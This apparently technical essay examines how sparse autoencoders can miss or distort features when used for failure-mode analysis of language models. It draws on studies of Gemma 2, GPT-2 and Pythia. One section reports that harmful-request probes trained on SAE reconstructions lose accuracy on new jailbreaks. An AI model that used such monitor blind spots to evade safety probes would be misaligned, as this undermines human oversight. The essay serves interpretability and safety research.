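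Not every new concept is a hazard. The bomb latent, for example, seems to be part of a safeguard, and the concern is that the safeguard might fail on a dangerous request.

Anthropic warns that a single comparison between models can surface thousands of unique features, too many for a reviewer to investigate by hand. Latent Scaling can filter them first with little effort, and its two ratios indicate which artefact is likely. For the few latents that look dangerous, the reviewer can also steer the base model with the same direction, as Kassem and colleagues do. If the base model then shows the behaviour, it probably had the capacity for it before fine-tuning, and the reviewer should note in the row that fine-tuning made the behaviour easier to trigger.

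## What the reconstruction of Gemma 2 leaves out

A worksheet built from latents omits the residual, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the residual in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. They found that much of it depends on the activation in a simple way, so it is not just noise that an analyst can ignore. They also found that some of it will probably remain however large the dictionary becomes.

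### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and ran public SAEs on them, including Gemma Scope's. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. They then fitted linear predictors on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

One predictor estimated the squared length of the residual, which measures how badly the SAE does on a given token. It accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in this squared length, depending on the model, layer and SAE. A small example shows how a linear formula can predict a squared length. Suppose the dictionary lacks two perpendicular features, A and B, which have strengths 3 and 2 whenever they are present. If both are present, the squared length of the residual is 9 + 4 = 13. Three times the amount of A in the activation plus twice the amount of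 B is also 13, and the formula still works when only one is present. We would therefore expect these high scores if the residual consisted largely of features that the dictionary lacks.

Predicting the residual itself, including its direction, is harder. A linear map from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, and less in SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. Shrinkage could account for some of this predictability, because Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But it isn't the whole explanation, because shrinkage alone would make the predicted residual point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the cosine between them was about 0.5.

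Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant also gave a good estimate of a larger SAE's error on the same token. So if an SAE with 16,000 latents reconstructs a passage badly, one with a million latents will probably reconstruct it badly too.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of features plus a remainder that no small set of directions can describe, such as noise:

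$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength, which is usually zero. They assume that an SAE learns approximate versions, $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$, of the $m$ most common features. The residual then has three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m} \left(w_i\, y_i - \hat{w}_i\, \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

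The toy raccoon's missing tail belongs in the last part, because the dictionary had a "ringed tail" latent that did not activate. Without that latent, the same 0.4 would count as an absent feature.

Nobody knows a real network's true features, so nobody can calculate these parts directly. Engels and colleagues instead split the residual by whether a linear map $B$ can predict it:

$$\text{linear error} = Bx, \qquad \text{nonlinear error} = (x - \hat{x}) - Bx$$

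If the dictionary has no latent for ringed tails, the residual contains the entire tail component of every picture, and a linear map can copy it from the activation. Suppose instead that it has a latent that outputs zero below a strength of 1. The reconstruction then omits a tail of strength 0.8 but fully includes one of strength 1.5, and no linear map can return 0.8 for the weak tail and zero for the strong one. The nonlinear error should therefore come mostly from the SAE's mistakes, and the linear error mostly from absent features and the dense remainder.

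Larger dictionaries reduced the linear error, but in the middle layers of Gemma 2 the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a fixed L0. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, with an L0 of about 60 and $W$ latents, the fitted curve is

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, W^{-0.317}$$

At 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were roughly equal. Combining this with the curve gives an approximate breakdown, as a share of the activations' variance:

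| Part of the residual | 16,384 latents | About 1 million latents | No limit on latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Linear error that remains | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Nonlinear error | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Total (FVU) | 31% | 22% | 19% |

The last column extrapolates the trend far beyond the largest SAE in the study. "Absent features" here means the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows, so the label depends on the model of activations above. In other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as the SAEs got larger.

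Engels and colleagues tested the interpretation on artificial data. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, so that they knew every feature, and then hid part of the dictionary and added noise. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added. The method worked less well on sums of random directions, so it seems to depend on activations being structured like SAE reconstructions.

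The linear and nonlinear errors in Gemma 2 were more alike than their names might suggest. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for those trained on the linear error. Latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. A slower, more thorough way of choosing latent activations reduced total FVU by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

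Features without latents are the most obvious gap in a failure-mode list because each one could be a missing row. If the nonlinear error comes from the SAE's own mistakes, it instead affects features that already have latents, so rows that look complete may describe those features inaccurately.

### Running the network on its reconstruction

Running the network on the reconstruction, as SAEBench does, shows how much later layers depend on what is missing. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), this raised the loss of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by 0.86 for the base model and 0.89 for the chat model. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so an increase of 0.86 means this probability fell by a factor of about 2.4 on a typical token. The similar increases show that an SAE trained on the base model can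 transfer to the chat model, although its error is large on both.

The added loss depends on where the SAE sits as well as on its FVU. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) compared SAEs trained on a single component's output with SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to (unrelated to the SAE's residual). The FVUs were similar, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increased the loss more. The paper suggests that this is because later layers receive all earlier layers' work through the stream, while a single component contributes only a small part of it.

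In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues measured reconstruction error in terms of training compute, which they considered more meaningful than loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations. The loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

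On the more usual "loss recovered" scale, the same SAE scored 98.2%. That scale gives 0% to a network whose activation has been set to zero, which is a very weak baseline. For example, if the normal loss were 2 and zeroing the activation raised it to 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2%. A safety reviewer who saw only that score could easily conclude that almost nothing was missing.

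The comparison with a smaller training budget is based on average loss, so it doesn't mean that the altered GPT-4 has the same abilities and faults as a model trained on that budget. The reconstruction might leave common grammar almost intact and ruin a rare skill.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a leading model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features. Even that many may not be enough, because Gao and colleagues found that their errors fitted a curve with a floor much better than one that fell towards zero. They suggested unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason. If the floor were only noise the network doesn't use, it would hardly matter for safety. Engels and colleagues tested this by adding each kind of error back to the reconstruction before the network used it. Each reduced the loss caused by the reconstruction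 roughly in proportion to the error's size, so the nonlinear error also contains something the network uses.

### Comparing SAE errors with random ones

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were "pathological". He replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points equally far from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, as measured by KL divergence. For many tokens, the two changed the predictions by about the same amount, but for many others the reconstruction changed them far more.

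This doesn't establish that SAEs were missing something especially important, because a random error may do unusually little damage. Suppose activations have 768 dimensions and later layers respond to only 50 of them. A random error would put about 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length in those 50. An error made of real features might put nearly all of it there, without being worse than any other error made of real features.

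Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore repeated the experiment with better comparisons. They confirmed Gurnee's result for random directions, then tested errors along the difference between two activations, which were either taken from other text or generated artificially with the same averages and correlations as real ones. They left the original activation out of these differences because subtracting it from itself does unusual damage. Compared with either kind of difference, the SAE errors were generally no longer unusually damaging. In layer 6, errors from SAEs with various L0 values did about as much damage as the artificial differences, although the match was weaker in some other layers.

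I think the reply refutes the claim that SAE errors are "pathological", at least for average errors in this model. But an analyst using FMEA still can't safely treat an SAE error as noise if it does as much damage as a difference between two real activations, because such an error lies in directions that the network responds to. The comparison of averages also doesn't explain the tokens on which Gurnee found the worst damage.

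A list of individual latents might leave something out even if the reconstruction were perfect. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by replacing each active latent with another that activates about as often. They gradually moved real activations towards these artificial ones and recorded when the network's final layer changed most sharply. This happened after about 50 steps on average, compared with 41 when they moved towards other real activations and 52 towards random points. Choosing latents with realistic angles between their directions reduced the average to 43.

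The network is also less sensitive to small disturbances around real activations than around the artificial ones, and the SAE's reconstruction error contributed little to this difference. The relationships between latents therefore matter too, and a worksheet that treats each latent as a separate component leaves them out.

### Detecting harmful requests from the reconstruction

It is hard to tell from an average loss which information has disappeared. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for information that matters for safety, namely whether a user's request is harmful. They used layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Their training set had about 4,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and included several jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A further test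 set used different prompt sources and different jailbreaks, and included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

A linear probe on the original activations scored above 0.999 on this further set. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. They then trained the same kind of probe on the reconstructions:

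| Reconstruction from | Drop on familiar kinds of prompt | Drop on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same type of SAE, trained further on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 means that the probability of a wrong ranking rose from less than 0.1% to about 5%. On familiar prompts, the drop was so small that a developer might not have noticed it. This small drop also shows that the reconstruction still contained information about harmful intent. But it had lost or distorted some of the information that lets a probe recognise harm in unfamiliar forms, such as new jailbreaks.

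Smith and colleagues also trained probes on a few latents at a time. A probe on any single latent could not fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, a probe did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on new ones. This is weaker evidence about the residual, because limiting a probe to 20 latents discards information that the full reconstruction may still contain.

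They had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely than thousands of raw numbers to pick up accidental patterns. They listed several possible reasons for the failure, only some of which involve the residual. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the network's concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or it may lack some of them. It may also represent misleading patterns just as well as useful ones.

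The comparison may even have favoured the ordinary probes slightly, because Smith and colleagues used an SAE to clean the data. One latent that separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so without the cleaning an ordinary probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harmfulness.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods matched SAEs at finding faults in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group criticises the habit of judging SAEs by reconstruction error and added loss instead of by how well they perform on useful tasks.

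In the 2026 paper *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be less effective when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, but argue that they are especially good at revealing concepts nobody had thought of. This is useful for FMEA because latents can suggest rows to add to a list. But the list can't be assumed complete, because a concept that exists only in the residual has no latent to reveal it.

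### Error nodes in circuits

The error terms in Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of Claude make the parts add up to the original computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues had already used error terms this way with SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, and draw a graph with a node for every latent and every error. An error node is a whole vector with no label, and it may contain many features or none.

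They measure each node's importance by its indirect effect. In their example, the model reads "The teacher" and then "The teachers", and the quantity of interest, $m$, is how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". The indirect effect of node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the researcher runs the first text but gives $a$ the value it had on the second:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\right) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

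To check a whole circuit, they replace every node outside it with that node's average value and calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all nodes averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all nodes averaged})}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than having no information about the particular sentence.

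In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the errors made up only 1–15% of the activations' variance, and circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects. But when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell severely. Errors in the outputs of individual components mattered less, as in Gemma Scope. Removing a few important latents while keeping every error also destroyed the ability, so the errors were necessary but not sufficient.

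*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report on a research project, examined the same grammatical task in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model has to choose "go" rather than "goes". When the researchers replaced the residual-stream errors in all but the last two layers with their averages at the last word, faithfulness fell to 0.13.

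With the errors kept at their averages, restoring as few as three latents per trial from layers 16 to 21 to their original values brought the performance back completely. Most of the errors' effect evidently reached the answer through later latents, so the same information passed through both the errors and the latents. Percentages from separate removals can therefore add up to far more than 100%, and the 87% figure doesn't mean that 87% of the behaviour happens in the residual and 13% in the latents.

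Restoring one latent for plural subjects in layer 18 did nothing on its own, although the researchers had hoped it would explain the effect. Restoring 25 latents from that layer raised faithfulness to about 0.6. The researchers suggest that the errors may contain the early steps of features that take several layers to form. The errors could also contain ordinary features that a series of SAEs missed, or older duplicate mechanisms left over from training. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

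In FMEA, a latent may therefore show a failure without showing where it began. If the model chose "goes", the analyst might find that a plural-subject latent in layer 19 was too weak and enter that in the worksheet. But the cause could lie several layers earlier, in an error node that nobody can describe.

The same project found that average faithfulness can be misleading. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.83 on average, but a few extreme values distorted that figure. When only the sentences on which the full model was confident were kept, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. A reviewer who took 0.53 to mean that the circuit partly worked on every sentence would not look for the ones on which it failed.

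### Why variance does not count failure modes

An SAE that explains 75% of the variance does not necessarily cover about 75% of the ways the network can fail, because variance gives the most weight to features that are common and strong, and a dangerous feature may be neither.

Suppose a network has a direction for requests to make a particular poison. It is active on one token in 100,000, and its squared size when active is 5% of the activations' average variance. Its share of the total variance is about

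$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

If the SAE leaves this direction out, its FVU might rise from 0.25 to 0.2500005. Researchers usually report FVU to two or three decimal places, so nobody would see the difference. It would take 20,000 such directions to make up 1% of the variance. The table above attributes 3% of the variance to features absent from a dictionary of about a million latents, which is enough for more than 60,000 such directions.

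The added loss would not reveal the gap either. If leaving out the direction raised the loss by 5 on every token where it was active, a severe error, the average loss would rise by only 0.00005. But in a service that processed a billion tokens a day with the same mix of text, the direction would be active on 10,000 of them.

More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, which would include about 40,000 tokens with this direction active. But a dictionary has a limited number of latents, and using one for a feature of the same size that occurs a hundred times as often would reduce the average error a hundred times as much. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it, as Engels and colleagues note. Features for rare hazards are therefore among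 those an SAE is most likely to miss.

A high FVU can also make a useful SAE look bad. A strong direction that tracks a word's position in the text might account for 10% of the variance and have nothing to do with any failure an analyst cares about. An SAE that missed this direction would have a much higher FVU than one that missed the poison direction, but would provide a better worksheet. One dominant direction can also inflate explained variance, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

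The gap would be easier to see on tokens where the missing direction is active. If that direction is perpendicular to the rest of the residual, the squared error on those tokens rises from 25% of the average variance to 30%. A reviewer with a set of poison requests could compare the residuals on those requests with the residuals on similar harmless ones, train a probe on the residual, or run the network on the reconstruction and see whether it still refuses the poison requests. Like the first-letter probes, these tests work only for a hazard that somebody has already thought of.

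## Top-ranked latents that disappear when training is repeated

In FMEA, analysts deal with the most consequential failures first, so an analyst with thousands of latents has to rank them. An obvious way is by ablation damage, which is how much worse the network predicts the next token when a latent is removed. But the top-ranked latents may have no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same network with the same data.

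Much of a dictionary changes between training runs, even before its latents are ranked. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents were shared between runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

### How much of a dictionary comes back

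Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small open model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents.

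Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had good labels. In a comparison of just two runs, one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it would activate. A clear label therefore doesn't show that the latent would appear in another run, and two analysts who each trained an SAE on the same network could end up with largely different worksheets.

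This might not matter much if the unmatched latents had little effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents have weak effects individually and that, as a group, they cover much the same space in every run. The SAEs seem to describe that space with different latents each time, as two people might describe the same floor with different pairs of axes. From these results alone, one would expect a ranking by ablation damage to put the unstable latents at the bottom.

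### The top of the ranking is the least stable part

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite for the highest-ranked latents. They trained top-k SAEs, with 64 latents active per token, on the middle layers of ten language models, and ranked the latents by how much the network's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if any direction in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, which is a more lenient rule than Paulo and Belrose's.

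In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The top-ranked latents were important by the usual measure, since removing just one could raise GPT-2's perplexity (roughly, the number of next tokens it is choosing between) by 17%. Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models showed the same pattern.

The problem fades quickly further down the ranking. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 latents were shared across runs, compared with 46% of the top 150 and 60% of the top 300. Across the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more likely to recur, which fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found. But if an analyst had time to examine only the top 50, nearly all of them would be latents that a second run would not reproduce.

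### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Massive activations are connected to attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw information from earlier ones. Each token has a fixed total of attention to distribute, even when no earlier token is useful, and tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks, receive much of it.

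A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have zero. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If all the other directions together have a variance of 100, this one accounts for 99% of the total. The direction along which activations vary most is called the first principal component, or PC1. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

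PC1 is a real part of the network's computation. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the overall average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, however, they could replace it with the average for the token's position in the text with almost no increase in loss. Those two models seem to depend on the signal being present, but its exact value carries little information about the text. An analyst could reasonably give it one worksheet row, for the loss of the attention sink.

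### Why removing one latent does so much damage

An SAE can reconstruct this single direction in many ways. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose a token's activation is $10v$. A dictionary could have one latent along $v$, or it could have these two:

$$d_+ = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

Suppose an SAE has two latents with directions $0.5v + 0.866u$ and $0.5v - 0.866u$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If both latents are active at strength 10, their $u$ parts cancel and the sum is $10v$. A top-k SAE limits only how many latents are active, so if it allows 64, it does not favor a single latent along $v$ over this pair. Another run might replace $u$ with $u'$, a direction perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. Latent directions from the two runs would then have a cosine of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and none would match,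 although both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly.

Ablation treats these latents very differently depending on whether the analyst removes one or both:

| Latents removed | Reconstruction | Squared error | Share of the error along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10v$ | 0 | – |
| $d_+$ only | $5v - 8.7u$ | 100 | 75% |
| Both | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Removing one latent causes as much squared error as removing both, and most of the error from removing one lies along $u$, where the original activation had no component. This error grows as the latents lean further from PC1. At 75 degrees instead of 60, removing one would leave a squared error of about 373, while removing both would still leave 100.

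Delisle and Tan call latents like these "tiles". Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a match in another run. To test whether broken cancellation caused the damage, they removed different parts of the contributions of GPT-2's top 50 latents. Removing the whole contributions, one latent at a time, raised the loss by a total of 4.83. Removing only the parts perpendicular to PC1 raised it by 4.71, and removing only the parts along PC1 raised it by 0.06. In the other models they tested, removing only the perpendicular parts caused at least 71% of the full damage.

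A worksheet would give each tile a high severity score, but the network has no component that could fail this way. The $u$ part exists only in the reconstruction, where other tiles normally cancel it.

The ranking also depends on what kind of failure the analyst simulates. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with another of its usual positive values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. Leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking raised the figure to 70% without any retraining. Neither remedy works in every model. With the first, only 27.5% recurred in Pythia-1.4B, and leaving out the first token in Qwen barely changes PC1's share of the variance.

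### What 99.96% explained variance can hide

Massive activations distort the overall score of an SAE as well. PC1 is perpendicular to everything else in the activation, which Delisle and Tan call the content, so the squared errors of the two parts add up. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

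The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain that much. The remaining 0.112% is content. The actual SAE has a total FVU of 0.00037, which means it explains 99.96% of the variance and misses 0.037%. Nearly all of the missed variance is content, so the SAE misses about 33% of the content (0.037/0.112).

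Total FVU can even rank two SAEs in the wrong order. The Gemma-2-2B SAE has a total FVU of 0.047, more than 100 times that of the Qwen SAE, but it leaves a smaller share of its content variance unexplained, only 21%. A reviewer who wanted to know which SAE more fully captures what its network represents would do better to compare unexplained content variance.

This problem affects some public SAEs more than others. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each activation first, which nearly removes it. For Gemma Scope, the content FVU is typically a few per cent higher than the total FVU, though in layer 21 of the 9-billion-parameter model it is 56% higher. For Gemma Scope 2, the content FVU is typically about twice the total.

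### Removing the dominant component

Delisle and Tan's correction, called bypass, subtracts the PC1 part from each activation, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds PC1 back before the network uses the reconstruction. The table gives the share of latents that recurred in another run:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top 50, standard | Top 50, bypass | Whole dictionary, standard | Whole dictionary, bypass |
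|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 73% | 47% | 44% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6% | 92% | 63% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 99.5% | 48% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87% | 93.5% | 58% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92% | 94.5% | 58% | 61% |

The problem did not occur in the two Gemma models or in the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance. Llama is an intermediate case because its massive activations occur almost entirely on the start-of-text token, so its tiles do less damage elsewhere.

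Bypass also improved reconstruction. In Qwen, the unexplained share of the content fell from 33% to 22%, and the loss added by running the network on the reconstruction fell by 44%. In the other models, content error fell by less than 5%. On a massive activation, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1, so bypass frees nearly all of them for content. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but it kept at least two-thirds of the gain in the four models tested when it was given one fewer latent to compensate.

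An analyst with an existing SAE can get much of the benefit without retraining by excluding from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4% of latents, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred when training was repeated. In GPT-2, the average ablation damage of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so severity was overstated about sevenfold in the original list.

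The new rankings were also more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model from "is" to "are" by copying the activations of five latents from a sentence with a plural subject. The verb also had to stay the same when only another noun became plural. In Pythia-1.4B, copying latents from the original top 50 or random latents never worked, while copying latents from the filtered list worked 32% of the time. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 and Qwen, at 9% and 4%. In Gemma-2-2B, either list worked about 65% of the time.

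Even with bypass, roughly a third to a half of each dictionary has no match in another run, as the last two columns of the table show. Tiles are only about 1% of the latents, so removing them changes which latents rank highest but has little effect on the rest.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Tiles look like part of the network but belong to the SAE. Dense latents can be the reverse, looking like a fault in the SAE but belonging to the network. Many SAEs contain these latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. They seem to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. An analyst might see a dense latent as a detector with many false alarms, or delete it as an SAE fault.

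In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the SAE's training procedure or from the network itself. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the network's activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents came back. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have come back both times.

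Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go either way from its average. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | The activation along the latent's direction rises or falls with that distance |
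| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion, which differs from text to text | Steering moves the continuation towards that idea |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Removing some of them changes how certain the prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a latent most promotes or suppresses share a letter |
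| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | The type of word predicts activation fairly well in early layers |
| PCA | The first principal component | One opposite pair reconstructs most of it |

The context-binding latents would be especially easy to record as failures. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. An analyst who had labelled the first latent "casinos" would count its activation on healthcare as false. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of a pair at a time and had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the most responsive pairs, the judge found about 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but more than half unclear when they came from other texts. A fixed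 label like "casinos" is clearly wrong, though the latents could still track something general that nobody has identified.

The retraining test shows that the space comes from the network, but not that each latent in it is a feature. Delisle and Tan's bypass, a nearly identical experiment, also made the suspicious latents disappear, even though the individual tiles were arbitrary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, because dense latents are so often active together, an SAE could reconstruct them equally well from a different set of directions covering the same space. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

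### Agreement between runs as a test

If chance determines many latents, an analyst might keep only those that recur. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure of quality. They argue that explanations are hard to replicate if the latents change with each run, and that stable latents would save researchers from labelling each new dictionary from scratch. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

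Song and colleagues think the pessimism about seeds is exaggerated. They pair the latents of two dictionaries and average the cosines of the pairs, ignoring sign. A top-k SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This score isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% for the same model, because an average doesn't show how many latents match. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary on a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

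Latents that partially match can still have unrelated labels. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one matched pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent was labeled as being about cancer and medical research, and the other about mathematical expressions and code. They also found that SAEs need much less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn stable latents. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of its latents closely matched the larger run's. With 5 million tokens, only 2% did.

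Theory gives some reason to expect SAEs from repeated training runs to agree. Song and colleagues show that two top-k SAEs must learn the same directions if they reconstruct varied enough data with zero error and if no dictionary can produce the same activation from two different sets of k latents. But real SAEs leave substantial errors, as the work on Gemma 2's residuals showed. Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result, but they assume that all the best solutions share one set of features, which is what is in doubt.

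A latent can be correct even if it doesn't recur. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial datasets, the SAE had twice as many latents as there were true features. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between learned and true directions but only 0.77 between runs, because the spare latents allowed several good ways to represent the same feature. On Pythia, the average similarity between runs was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents but 0.51 for the rarest. An analyst who kept only recurring latents would therefore discard many of the rare ones, and a dangerous request may well activate only a rare one.

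A latent that recurs isn't necessarily right, either, because every run is trained on the same objective. In the earlier example of a dictionary with no room for "whiskers", every run that reached the lowest error would learn the same tilted "cat" latent, which would activate on raccoons.

An activity penalty can also make runs agree by favouring one of several equally accurate descriptions. When Delisle and Tan added one to their top-k SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%. Yet 73% of those latents were still partly aligned with PC1, and the number of such latents in each dictionary grew from about 65 to about 1,300. The SAEs still divided PC1 among many latents, but now did so consistently across runs. This kind of penalty also favours absorption, so an S latent could fail to activate on "short" in run after run.

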